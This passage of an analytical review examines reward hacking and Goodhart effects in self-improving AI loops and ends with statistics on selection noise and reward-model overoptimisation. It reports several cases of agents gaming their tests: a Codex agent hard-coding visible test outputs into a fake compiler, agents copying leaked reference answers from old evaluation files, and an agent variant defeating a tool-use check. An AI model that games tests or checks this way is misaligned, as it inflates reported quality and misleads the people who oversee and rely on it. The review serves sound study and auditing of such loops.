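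The most blatant exploit came from a task to write a compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. OpenAI's Codex agent ran the 46 visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. Its "compiler" looked up each input in the table and printed the stored answer, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The outer loop selected the lookup table because it had the higher visible score.

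Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues say this is not deliberate hacking, but they still count it in the gap.

The gap is hard to interpret as a rate of reward hacking because the held-out tests are harder, so an agent that didn't game the visible tests but lacked the ability to pass the harder ones would also show a gap. A program that failed every test would have a gap of zero. The researchers' follow-up experiments suggest that the gap has several causes. When they added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, so on that task the agent had been capable but had lacked the signal those tests provided. On the compiler task the gap grew by 25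 points, and on several others it barely moved, probably because the combinations were too difficult.

SpecBench also tested a C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision and that nobody had optimised against the benchmark. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all its failures were invalid programs that it should have rejected. Its developers had used a large test suite that contained only valid programs, so the suite did not test whether the compiler rejected invalid ones. The gap between the two scores is therefore a good estimate of how much a visible score overstates a program's quality, which is what an audit needs, but it is a poor measure of hacking.

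Longer searches did not close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. Reward hacking has become less common in other loops. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), its rate on tasks outside the selection benchmark fell from 55% to 32% during self-improvement.

### Proxy gains without real gains

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier version of SpecBench with a different design, found that in 73.8% of GPU-kernel optimisations and 46.8% of algorithm optimisations, the agent improved the score it could see but not the score the researchers cared about.

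A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as normalising a layer of a neural network. The agents tried to speed up 43 kernels and could see how fast each ran on its own. The researchers then put each new kernel into a complete model and measured how fast it trained. On the ten algorithm problems, the agents could see results on a limited set of test cases, but the researchers scored them on the full set. Three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran for 100 steps, with three trials per task.

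The researchers recorded a hack whenever a kernel ran faster alone but the whole model trained no faster, or the test on the whole model failed. This definition covers some real exploits, such as turning off the calculations that training depends on or writing code that works only for inputs of a particular size. But it would also cover a genuine speed-up of a kernel that accounts for 1% of training time, if the effect on the whole model was too small to measure. In the algorithm problems, a hack meant doing better on the visible cases and no better on the full set, which is ordinary overfitting. I would therefore read 73.8% as the share of optimisations whose visible gain brought no measurable benefit in use, which is a problem for anyone running such a loop, whatever the cause.

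The gap between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a real gain grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. This is consistent with a loop that finds most of its real improvements early and then keeps selecting any change that still raises the score.

### The agents that read the answer key

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reports on loops he ran for months in production, mostly for reviewing contracts. One language model rewrote another's instructions, and the loop kept the versions that scored best. In many of the tests, a third model judged whether an answer matched a reference answer.

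In some early runs, the agents under test could read files, and their working folders still held the results of previous evaluations, including the reference answers. When a task seemed ambiguous, an agent would list the folder, open the old results and copy the answer to the current case. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We will output this exact string." Wahi later reran the same tests after deleting the old results and removing the file tools.

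| Test suite | Cases | Score with answers in reach | Clean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract analysis | 47 | 100% | 68.1% |
| Scope misclassification | 17 | 100% | 35.3% |
| Deliverables language | 17 | 100% | 70.6% |
| Template completeness | 18 | 100% | 83.3% |
| Co-employment risk | 19 | 100% | 78.9% |
| Policy placement | 9 | 100% | 88.9% |

Wahi discovered the leak because of a mistake in the contract suite. One reference answer listed a full stop in a standard introductory sentence as a fatal legal violation. The agents with access to the files gave that answer, which no honest reading of the contract would produce. Wahi now plants such impossible cases on purpose.

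The size of the inflation is less certain than its existence. The scores come from single runs on small suites, and the two scores in the last row of the table differ by one case. The clean runs also removed the agents' file tools along with the answers. Wahi describes an agent without tools that timed out on four cases because it was instructed to read a file first. If this happened in any of the clean baselines, the missing tools account for part of the difference. The six suites are the ones, out of ten, where he found the exploit, so we can't use them to estimate how common it is.

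These compromised headline numbers would have made the system look perfect to a manager reading the report. They would also have stalled any loop that relied on them, because the loop could not improve on 100% or choose between two versions that both scored 100%.

The same loops produced several quieter failures:

- An optimiser noticed that a judge favoured certain technical terms, and it told the agent to begin every explanation with them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding faulty clauses.
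- A bug in the data pipeline had labelled some illegal clauses as acceptable. The optimiser treated the agent's correct warnings as errors and deleted the tax rules that produced them.
- In a loop for tuning a judge, a rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable, and the software silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for each. Because human scores clustered near 3, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop kept the empty guide.

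The first two cases used fixed judges, unlike loops that train the judge on their own output. Failures of this sort did not happen constantly. Over roughly fifty iterations, Wahi's automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes, six of which simply lowered the pass rate.

### Is this adversarial Goodhart?

Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial type requires an agent that has its own goal and manipulates the measure. The empty scoring guide clearly falls outside it, because no human or machine had worked out that unreadable replies would earn a 3. The loop kept the change only because the number went down. Selection on the score alone can reward an unintended exploit, as it did with the organisms and repair programs in the previous section.

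The agents that read the answer key are the strongest candidates for deliberate gaming. In their written reasoning, they identify the text as the reference answer and plan to copy it, which no random mutation does. This shows that they knew what they were copying, but not that they wanted something different from their designers. An agent that is told to produce the right answer and copies it from a file in its folder may be following its instructions literally.

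Variant 114 lies between these cases. The agent disobeyed an explicit instruction, but its comment in the code describes the change as a switch to a structured format, a common kind of tidying. Zhang and colleagues found that hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the checking functions. If the changes had been made without regard to the check, and selection alone had favoured those that fooled it, hiding the functions should have made no difference. So the model writing the changes was probably responding to the checking code it could see. It may have been looking for a way round the check, or it may have taken the check as a description of what the researchers wanted and tried to satisfy it. This evidence is weak because Zhang and colleagues give no rates.

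The C compiler involved both processes: an agent wrote the lookup table, and the outer loop then selected it over an honest program. Because the loop can select exploits in this way, the rarity of deliberate ones is only partly reassuring. If one proposal in fifty contains an exploit that beats every honest candidate, a loop that tries 100 independent proposals has an 87% chance of including at least one, and a rule that keeps the highest score will keep it. The loop as a whole can therefore behave like an adversary even if the proposer has no persistent aim of its own.

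Self-review had mixed effects on hacking, though it ought to catch exploits that are mostly accidents. In the GPU-kernel experiment, the model was periodically shown its recent changes and scores and asked whether it was exploiting the benchmark. On the kernels, the rate of hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% when a review followed each new best score, and to 61.5% when reviews followed a random 15% of steps. Reviews after 10% or 20% of steps did not lower the rate, which suggests that some of the apparent benefit may be noise. On the algorithm problems, a review after each new best score raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

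## How much apparent progress comes from picking the luckiest score?

The loops in the previous section gained points by gaming their tests. A loop can also gain points without gaming them, because every score includes some luck and the loop tends to keep the luckiest versions. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, and simple statistics predict its size fairly well.

### How much of a lead is real

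A system that would solve half of all the tasks its designers care about will rarely pass exactly 100 when tested on 200 of them. Its score will typically miss 50% by about 3.5 percentage points, which is the standard error, √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200).

Suppose a proposer writes many variants of this system. Let T be a variant's true performance and X its measured score, both in points relative to the average variant. Then X = T + E, where E is the measurement error. We assume T and E are independent and normally distributed with mean zero.

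To find the expected value of T for a given X, split T into a multiple of the score, bX, and a remainder, T − bX. The covariance between the remainder and the score is var(T) − b(var(T) + var(E)), which is zero when

b = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E)).

Under our assumptions, zero covariance implies independence, so with this b the remainder is independent of the score and averages zero. The expected true performance of a variant with score X is therefore bX. Animal breeders use the same ratio to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring.

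If the true performance of the variants has a standard deviation of 2 points, var(T) is 4. The standard error of 3.5 points makes var(E) about 12.5, so b is 4 / 16.5, or 0.24. A variant that measures 8 points ahead of the average is therefore expected to be about 2 points ahead in true performance. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so the variant still has an almost 90% chance of being better than the average one. The loop is probably right to prefer it, but the measured gain is about four times the expected true gain.

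### The winner's curse

A loop usually picks the highest-scoring of several candidates. The highest of four normal draws is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 16 is 1.77 above it. In the example, measured scores have a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so the top scorer of four candidates appears to lead the average by 4.2 points, but its true lead is 1.0. The top scorer of 16 appears to lead by 7.2 points, but its true lead is 1.7. Going from four candidates to 16 therefore adds 0.7 points of real performance and 2.3 points of overstatement. Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

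In a real loop, the candidates in a batch compete against the same incumbent on the same tasks. Hu and Tang therefore split the error into a part shared by all the candidates and a part specific to each one. If the incumbent happened to do badly on these tasks, every candidate looks better by the same amount. This shared error cannot change which candidate ranks first, but it can make that candidate look better than the incumbent when it isn't. Hu and Tang apply the shrinkage only to a candidate's lead over its batch average.

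They checked the formula in loops where small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, scoring every candidate on 600 tasks that the loop never used. With 16 selection tasks, the winner's real lead over its batch was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting. Across all settings and test sizes, the formula's predictions of this ratio were off by 0.06 on average. The error fell to 0.03 when they replaced the normal distribution with the actual spread of effects, which included a few disastrous rewrites.

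Hu and Tang's preregistered runs show how these errors build up over a whole loop. With 16 reused tasks, the final selection score exceeded accuracy on the 600 untouched tasks by 13 to 20 points. With 256 tasks, the excess was 1 to 5 points. The noise also reduced real progress in sorting questions into 50 types, where the smaller of two models gained 24.2 points with 256 selection tasks but only 13.7 with 16. On school maths problems, the larger set made no clear difference, since no version of the loop gained more than about 3 points.

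The problem is worse when the starting point is already good, because there is less real progress to find. The table shows average gains in points for a loop that started from a competent instruction, and for GEPA, a widely used prompt optimiser, restarted from its own best program.

| Loop and task | Reported gain, 16 selection tasks | Real gain | Reported gain, 256 selection tasks | Real gain |
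|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own loop, question types | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Own loop, bank customers' messages | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, question types | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, bank customers' messages | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

Each figure for Hu and Tang's own loop averages only four runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. But with 16 tasks, the reported gains exceed the real ones by far more than this noise could explain.

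### What a loop reports when no proposal helps

If the variants do not differ at all, b is zero and the whole lead is luck. Chen and colleagues calculated that in this case a loop accepts about four of 99 useless proposals. The incumbent is always the highest scorer so far, so the loop accepts the first proposal if it has the higher of two scores, the second if it has the highest of three, and so on. When the errors are independent and come from the same distribution, every score has an equal chance of being the highest. The probabilities of acceptance are therefore 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/100, and their sum, about 4.2, is the expected number of accepted changes.

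The reported gain is the largest of the 100 errors minus the error in the original system's score. If the errors are normal, the largest averages 2.51 standard errors above zero, and the original's averages zero. At 3.5 points per standard error, the loop reports an average gain of about 9 points, none of it real. This false gain grows slowly with the number of candidates scored, regardless of how many rounds they are spread over. A thousand useless proposals would produce about 6.5 accepted changes and a gain of about 11 points.

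About half of the accepted changes come within the first 11 proposals, so the best score climbs quickly and then flattens. A loop that makes real improvements but finds fewer of them over time produces a similar curve.

Real candidates are scored on the same tasks, so their errors are not independent, and the false gain is smaller. If the 200 tasks happen to be easy, every score is too high, but this shared error does not make one candidate look better than another. When every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the false gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it to about 4.4 points. The expected number of accepted changes stays at 4.2 unless the correlation is perfect, in which case the loop accepts nothing. In practice, ties between scores would lower this number somewhat.

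Hu and Tang's measurements suggest that testing a rewrite and its incumbent on the same tasks reduces the noise in the comparison. With 200 tasks, their figures imply a standard error of 1.2 to 3.2 points for the difference in scores. If each version solved half the tasks and their results were unrelated, the standard error would be 5 points.

A loop's operators can measure the false gain directly by running the loop with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help. Chen and colleagues found such a control in only 17 of 90 studies of self-improving systems, although a human check of a sample suggests they may have missed some controls.

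To measure the noise, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, gave an unchanged Qwen3-8B the same 200 maths problems twice, on a setting that should make it repeat its answers. The second time, it solved 6 problems it had failed before and failed 9 it had solved. If the researchers had trained the model between the two runs, they might have reported these changes as learning and forgetting. Most of the noise came from the server processing many requests together. In a separate test, sending the requests one at a time cut the number of problems that switched between solved and failed from 16 to 4.

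Xu and colleagues also examined a common test of whether training gives a model new abilities. Researchers list the problems that the model never solved in 128 attempts before training, then count how many it solves at least once in 128 attempts afterwards. On competition problems, the untrained model solved between 0% and 36% of its previously unsolved problems, depending on which two evaluations were compared. Models trained on their own answers solved 17% to 36%, so this test could not distinguish their training from no training. A model trained on a stronger model's answers solved 55% to 67%, well above the untrained model's range.

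### Why reusing one test set defeats ordinary corrections

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why loops accept changes that don't help. First, picking the highest-scoring of several candidates in each round favours lucky ones. Second, each extra round is another chance to accept a change that doesn't help. Third, the loop tests new candidates on tasks whose earlier results helped to shape those candidates, a problem the paper calls adaptive dependence.

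Ordinary corrections for multiple comparisons account for the number of candidates and rounds by raising the standard of evidence for each test. A researcher who runs 100 tests and accepts a 5% risk of any false positive can require each result to be one that luck would produce only once in 2,000 tries. But the correction assumes that whoever wrote the candidates had no information about the test set, and earlier scores give a proposer some of that information.

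Someone submits 99 sheets of random guesses on a test of 200 yes-or-no questions and learns only the total score of each. Her best sheet will score about 59%, which is below the roughly 62% that the correction for 100 tests requires.

She then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below half, so that nearly all the sheets score slightly above half. For her hundredth sheet, she answers each question with the majority vote of the other 99. Each total revealed a little about the answer key, and the vote combines that information. The hundredth sheet scores about 71% on average and easily passes the correction, although she would still get only 50% on new questions.

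Something similar can happen even when a proposer isn't trying to reconstruct an answer key, because each version builds on the winners of earlier tests. When Hu and Tang ran GEPA, which reuses its validation tasks throughout, the worst overstatements were 1.1 to 1.9 times as large as the winner's-curse formula predicted. They point out that the tasks had already shaped GEPA's pool of candidates before it chose the best one.

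The lock-in that Hu and Tang suspect would have the opposite effect. In their 16-task runs, when the incumbent had itself won a selection, the measured gains from accepted changes were too high by 5.2 points on average, while the formula for fresh tasks predicts 9.7 points.

Most accepted changes can still be real. Sun and colleagues let a language model spend 200 rounds modifying a program that classifies forest types, with a reused set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples. Under acceptance rules modelled on existing loops, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no improvement on separate data. Their remedy, REUSE, tells the model only whether each change was accepted and requires stronger evidence as the search goes on.

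### Two loops whose winners faced another test

In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 to turn a small, raw language model into a useful general assistant. Over 104 hours, the agents tried different training recipes and requested 255 full evaluations on six development tasks. Zhou and colleagues describe this process as hill climbing on a noisy score.

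Chen and colleagues re-evaluated 23 of the best candidates with new random seeds. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. Without selection, we would expect this for about half of them, and a split this uneven would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. The winners had therefore been lucky, but this count does not measure how much luck raised their scores.

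Other figures suggest that the effect on the final result was small. The team's model rose from 15.9 to 67.3 on the development tasks, where the official assistant version of the same model scored 66.5. On a second set of tasks, which the agents did not know existed, it rose from 9.2 to 48.2, against 47.9 for the official version. The agents' choices did not affect the official version, so if selection had greatly inflated the team's development score, the team's lead should have disappeared on the second set. It shrank from 0.8 points to 0.3, a small change compared with the gain of more than 50 points on the development tasks. The 67.3 was also measured afresh after the campaign, so it was not picked as the luckiest of several evaluation runs, though the model may still have happened to suit those six tasks.

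In *MedForge-RSI*, Chen and Feng (2026) ran 49 configurations of a loop around a frozen model that detects faked medical scans. In each of 20 rounds, the model classifies 40 new labelled images, then examines its mistakes, writes notes and builds image-analysis tools. The loop keeps a change only if the model gets at least as many of those 40 images right and loses at most one correct answer on 100 validation images. Some useless or slightly harmful changes will pass this lenient test. Even so, they found that acceptance testing contributed more than any other single component.

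They report that the best result from a single run often failed to replicate when the loop learned from a different stream of images. Some techniques replicated, such as comparing a tool's readings with those from earlier images of known status, but others did not, such as choosing between candidates in a tournament.

Two kinds of luck could explain a good run that does not replicate. The final score may have overestimated the detector's performance, or the run may have received unusually helpful images and produced a better detector. In the second case, the gain is real, but the method would not reliably produce it again.

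The strongest configuration's detector seems to have improved. Its average on four test sets of 200 images rose from 75.0% to 84.4%. If all 49 configurations had been equally good, scoring noise on 800 images would have put the best about 3 points above a typical one, well short of the 9.4-point gain. Accuracy also rose on a further 4,000 images, from 76.5% to 87.9%.

Chen and colleagues cite a similar result from a controlled study of agents that evolve their own skills. Of 11 skills selected by validation score, 9 also improved test performance.

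### Can luck alone make a system worse?

In the normal model, b is never negative, so a higher score never implies lower expected true performance. The best-scoring variant in a batch is on average at least as good as one chosen at random, and in the null loop the expected change in true performance is exactly zero. Luck inflates the score and uses up rounds on changes that do nothing. Lock-in may also make the loop miss some small improvements. In Hu and Tang's later rounds, 14% of candidates appeared to beat the incumbent by less than 2 points, and the loop accepted almost none of them.

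These results assume that the average proposal is no worse than the incumbent. After the first round, Hu and Tang's average rewrite was worse, by between 0.2 and 13.5 points depending on the setting, and the expected true gain shrinks towards that negative average. If the average proposal loses 3 points, while the spread of true effects is still 2 points and the error in the measured lead is still 3.5, a proposal that measures 8 points ahead has an expected true gain of −3 + 0.24 × 11, or about −0.3 points. In this example, the loop should accept only proposals that measure at least 9.4 points ahead. If it accepts every positive lead, its performance will drift downward as Hu and Tang derived, because noise hides the harm done by bad proposals.

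The decline in the exploratory runs occurred when the loop sorted bank customers' messages, and it did not replicate. In the eight preregistered runs on that task with 16 selection tasks, the selection score rose by 12.5 points on average, while true performance ended 0.6 points below the start, with a standard error of 0.7. True performance fell in four of the eight runs.

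## When does pushing a score higher make real performance fall?

The model of luck in the previous section assumed normal errors independent of true performance, so a higher score never meant lower expected performance. Real errors can violate those assumptions. In extremal Goodhart, the proxy fails among the unusual variants that a long search reaches, as it did with the block creatures that fell over, and performance can fall even after early rounds brought real gains.

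### Heavy tails in the error

El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the score as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. They find that the effect of stricter selection on G among the top-scoring candidates depends on the tails of the distributions of G and ξ, meaning how quickly the probability of very large values shrinks.

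In an invented example, half of all variants are good, with a true score of 10, and half are bad, with a true score of 0. Measurement adds an error of at least 1 point to every score, and the chance that the error reaches x points is 1/x³. To score at least 20, a good variant needs an error of at least 10, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance. A bad variant needs an error of at least 20, which has a 1 in 8,000 chance. So on average, eight good variants reach 20 for every bad one.

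| Score required | Share of variants that reach it | Share of those that are good |
|---|---|---|
| none | all | 50% |
| 11 | 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,800 | 89% |
| 50 | 1 in 85,000 | 66% |
| 100 | 1 in 840,000 | 58% |

Although the correlation between score and goal across all variants is 0.985, a variant that scores 100 does so almost entirely because of a rare, extreme error. Ten points of real quality barely affect its chance of scoring that high.

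If the errors had the same spread but were normally distributed, an error of 10 would be so much more common than an error of 20 that nearly every top scorer would be good, and stricter selection would only raise that share. If the errors were exponentially distributed, each extra point of error would cut the probability by the same factor, so the ratio of good to bad variants would stay constant above a certain score and stricter selection would not improve it.

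El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the goal is spread evenly between two limits, exponential errors lead to what they call a weak Goodhart effect, in which the average goal stops rising as the score rises. Errors that follow a power law, like those in the table, lead to a strong one, in which the average goal falls as the score rises. If the goal also follows a power law, the outcome depends on whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail. When the goal does, the score becomes an increasingly good guide among the top candidates, because an extreme score is then more likely to reflect extreme quality.

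They also derive a rough rule for power-law errors. If the score has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting much more strictly than the top half can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits mark where harm can begin, not where it becomes large. In the invented example, the share of good variants starts to fall once we select more strictly than the top half, but it is still 89% among the top 1 in 1,800. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, where both goal and error follow power laws, the strong effect appears only when selection keeps about one candidate in four million.

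If the error is independent of the goal, over-selection can erase the gains, but the selected variants still do no worse on average than unselected ones. Their average can fall below that level only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case by giving the worst variants the heaviest-tailed errors. The average error is zero for every value of the goal, yet strict enough selection drives the expected goal value of the selected variants towards minus infinity. Something similar happened in SpecBench, where a compiler scored so well because it used a lookup table instead of compiling.

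*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the theory to errors that depend on the goal. Its "benign" category covers cases where optimisation remains useful.

Feedback between a system and its surroundings may be one source of heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users gradually come to like whatever it shows them. Their test of the algorithm underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 random settings, the test score correlated with the goal at 0.8, but the setting with the best test score scored 986 on the goal, while the best available setting scored 56,539. They present the simulation as suggestive, not as evidence that this happens in practice.

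### The rise and fall of a learned score

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a study of reward models by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. A reward model is a neural network that learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Developers then train a chatbot to score well on it. Collecting enough human judgements to track true quality would have been expensive, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" judge in place of people. Smaller reward models trained on its labels for pairs of answers served as proxies.

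The simplest way to optimise against a proxy is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The researchers measured the strength of this optimisation with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The KL divergence of the kept answers from the model's original ones is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 when n is 1,000.

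Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score then changes by

R = d(α − βd),

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β is the rate at which over-optimisation erodes it. If α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain is d − 0.1d². Its slope, 1 − 0.2d, is zero at d = 5, where the gain peaks at 2.5. At d = 10 the whole gain has gone, and beyond that the answers are worse than the original ones, although the proxy score is still rising. In general the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β, so halving β doubles both the safe distance and the best achievable gain.

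These round numbers only illustrate the shape. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n sampling would mean choosing from about 200 billion answers, while the real experiments stopped at 60,000, or a d of about 3.2. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it in the larger experiment, and it fit those results too.

They attribute the β term mainly to extremal Goodhart. Normally distributed, independent errors could not cause the fall, so the likely cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Consistent with this, β shrank smoothly as the proxy got larger. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance.

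Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model to raise the proxy score, produced a different curve, d(α − β log d). This curve also rises and then falls, but the coefficients of the two formulas are not comparable.

### Refreshing the judge, and later revisions

Developers often collect new human judgements during training and build a new reward model from them. Gao and colleagues worked out what their reinforcement-learning formula implies if this happens in k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k. Adding up the rounds gives

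R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Refreshing the judge therefore adds βd log k to the final gold score. For a fixed total distance, each further refresh adds less than the one before, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) stresses these diminishing gains. But the formula also implies that the peak is k times as far out and k times as high, because each round starts on a fresh curve. A developer who can pay for new judgements could therefore keep improving the system. The calculation assumes that α and β stay constant and that distances add up, and Gao and colleagues expected it to break down when the rounds became very short.

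The reinforcement-learning curve has also held up for methods that train a chatbot directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the chatbot's answers to human-written ones. The same formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length, which such training is known to over-reward, changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality but did not stop the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

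It is less clear whether larger models over-optimise more. Gao and colleagues found that language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same distance, although the larger one gained less. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) compares this with two conflicting results. In direct training, a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one, but in other experiments more capable agents often achieved higher proxy rewards and lower true ones. The second result is more worrying for self-improvement, because the system doing the optimising is supposed to become more capable.

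The main revision in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) concerns the data behind the proxy. The paper models the true quality of possible answers as normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M different answers and contains no information about the rest, so anyone using it can do no better than pick the best of 2M random draws, which is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2M)) better than average. (The full result also allows for the fact that only some comparisons are relevant to a given question.) The KL divergence K also limits the improvement to σ√(2K), and the smaller limit applies.

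Raising this limit takes a lot of data. It is 3.9σ with 1,000 comparisons and 5.4σ with a million, an increase of less than 40% for a thousand times as much data. The safe amount of optimisation also grows only with log M. For best-of-n sampling, K is roughly log n − 1, so searching ten times as many candidates requires about ten times as many comparisons.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on M comparisons, where M ranged from 600 to 300,000. They used each proxy to choose from up to 8,192 answers per question and recorded the best gold score it achieved. This score grew roughly as √log M. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, log M explained 99.0%, and a formula proportional to M explained only 57%. The experiment shows that the score rises slowly with more comparisons, but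 it doesn't settle the exact formula.

The theory explains why gains level off, but not why they reverse. In Aouad and colleagues' model, optimising a proxy that made the best possible use of its data would never lower real performance. Performance falls only if the proxy is wrong about unusual answers in a way its data don't justify, which is also how Gao and colleagues explained their β.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, because doing so would require a mathematical description of the goal. It concludes that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on how far they optimise. Gao and colleagues' prediction for 60,000 answers is a partial counterexample, but they could make it only because they had a gold judge and had already measured the earlier part of the curve. Developers who can audit a system don't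 need a formula for the goal either. But audits of ordinary variants reveal little about rare, extreme errors, so the paper's argument is stronger when the error has a heavy tail than when performance declines smoothly.

### Why the curve turns, and when to stop

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a geometric explanation. They study small simulated worlds in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. They represent each way of behaving as a point, defined by how often the agent takes each action in each state. These points form a solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and total reward rises steadily in that direction.

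Suppose the true reward points north-east and the proxy points north. An agent that starts inside the solid and heads north improves on both. Eventually it hits a face and must slide along it to continue. If the face slopes to the north-west, sliding still raises the proxy, but it lowers the true reward if it takes the agent further west than north. This can happen at each new face, and the risk grows as optimisation continues because the path bends further from the proxy's direction.

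The researchers generated grids, trees and random worlds, paired each true reward with proxies at various angles to it, and collected 30,400 results. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them, so a fall was common but not the usual outcome. The researchers drew the rewards at random, so this figure does not estimate how often real proxies fail. Falls were less likely when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was small.

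The geometry also gives a stopping rule. Suppose we know that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. A step at an angle φ to the proxy might lower the true reward once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is when the proxy rises at less than sin θ times its fastest possible rate. If θ is 30 degrees, the agent should stop when each step raises the proxy by less than half as much as an unobstructed step of the same length would.

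With a correct θ, the rule prevented the fall in every experiment. But it stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward within that angle might fall, even if the true reward is still rising. On average, this lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. If the designers underestimate θ, the rule can fail completely. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it for cases where avoiding a fall is essential.

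### When the first accepted change already does harm

Stopping early helps only if real performance rises before it falls. In Moser and colleagues' timed benchmark, introduced in the first section, real performance falls from the first update.

The original program solves all 100 tasks but idles until just after the time limit. After i updates, the program immediately answers the first i tasks correctly, gives wrong answers to the last i, and still solves the rest too slowly.

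| Accepted updates | Correct in time | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Timed score | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 98 | 1 | 1 | 99 |
| 10 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The gate accepts all 50 updates, and the transfer ratio over the whole run is −1. In the final version, the timed score and true performance are both 50, so an auditor who examined only that version would find the benchmark accurate. The auditor would have to compare it with the original to see the loss.

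The harm occurs because the gate gives a score of zero to both a slow correct answer and a wrong one. A program can therefore replace a slow correct answer with a wrong one without lowering its score, while speeding up another task. This involves no attempt to deceive the gate, since each program is a fixed list of instructions that never inspects or responds to it, unlike the self-referring programs used in the same paper's impossibility theorems.

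A longer time limit separates the two. If the benchmark allows one minute per task and the slow answers take two, a three-minute test would give the original program 100 and the tenth version 90. If the longer test that Moser and colleagues recommend were run every ten rounds, it would catch the decline after ten tasks had been lost. The same construction works against any fixed limit if the program idles long enough, but losses could then stay hidden only among tasks that take longer than the new limit.

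At every step, an update that speeds up one task without breaking anything would get the same timed score as the harmful one, and the gate would accept either. So whether performance falls depends on which kind the proposer writes more often. A language model can speed up code in many harmless ways, but the easiest way is often to skip difficult work.

### What applies to a loop that edits its own code

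The over-optimisation curves and the stopping rule both depend on a measure of how far the search has gone, and there is no agreed measure for an agent that rewrites its own harness. Counting accepted edits or changed lines would give similar weight to a renamed variable and a new search strategy.

The KL divergence between the old and new agents' outputs is well defined, but Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare optimisation methods. In best-of-n sampling, it grows roughly with log n. In reinforcement learning, it grew approximately with the square of the number of steps, and both the gains and the losses required much more divergence than in best-of-n. A self-editing loop resembles reinforcement learning in that each step modifies the result of the previous one. Gao and colleagues also point out that some changes increase the divergence without affecting either score, while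 a tiny, well-aimed change can transform behaviour. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, variant 114 defeated the check on its tool use by changing only how the harness recorded that use.

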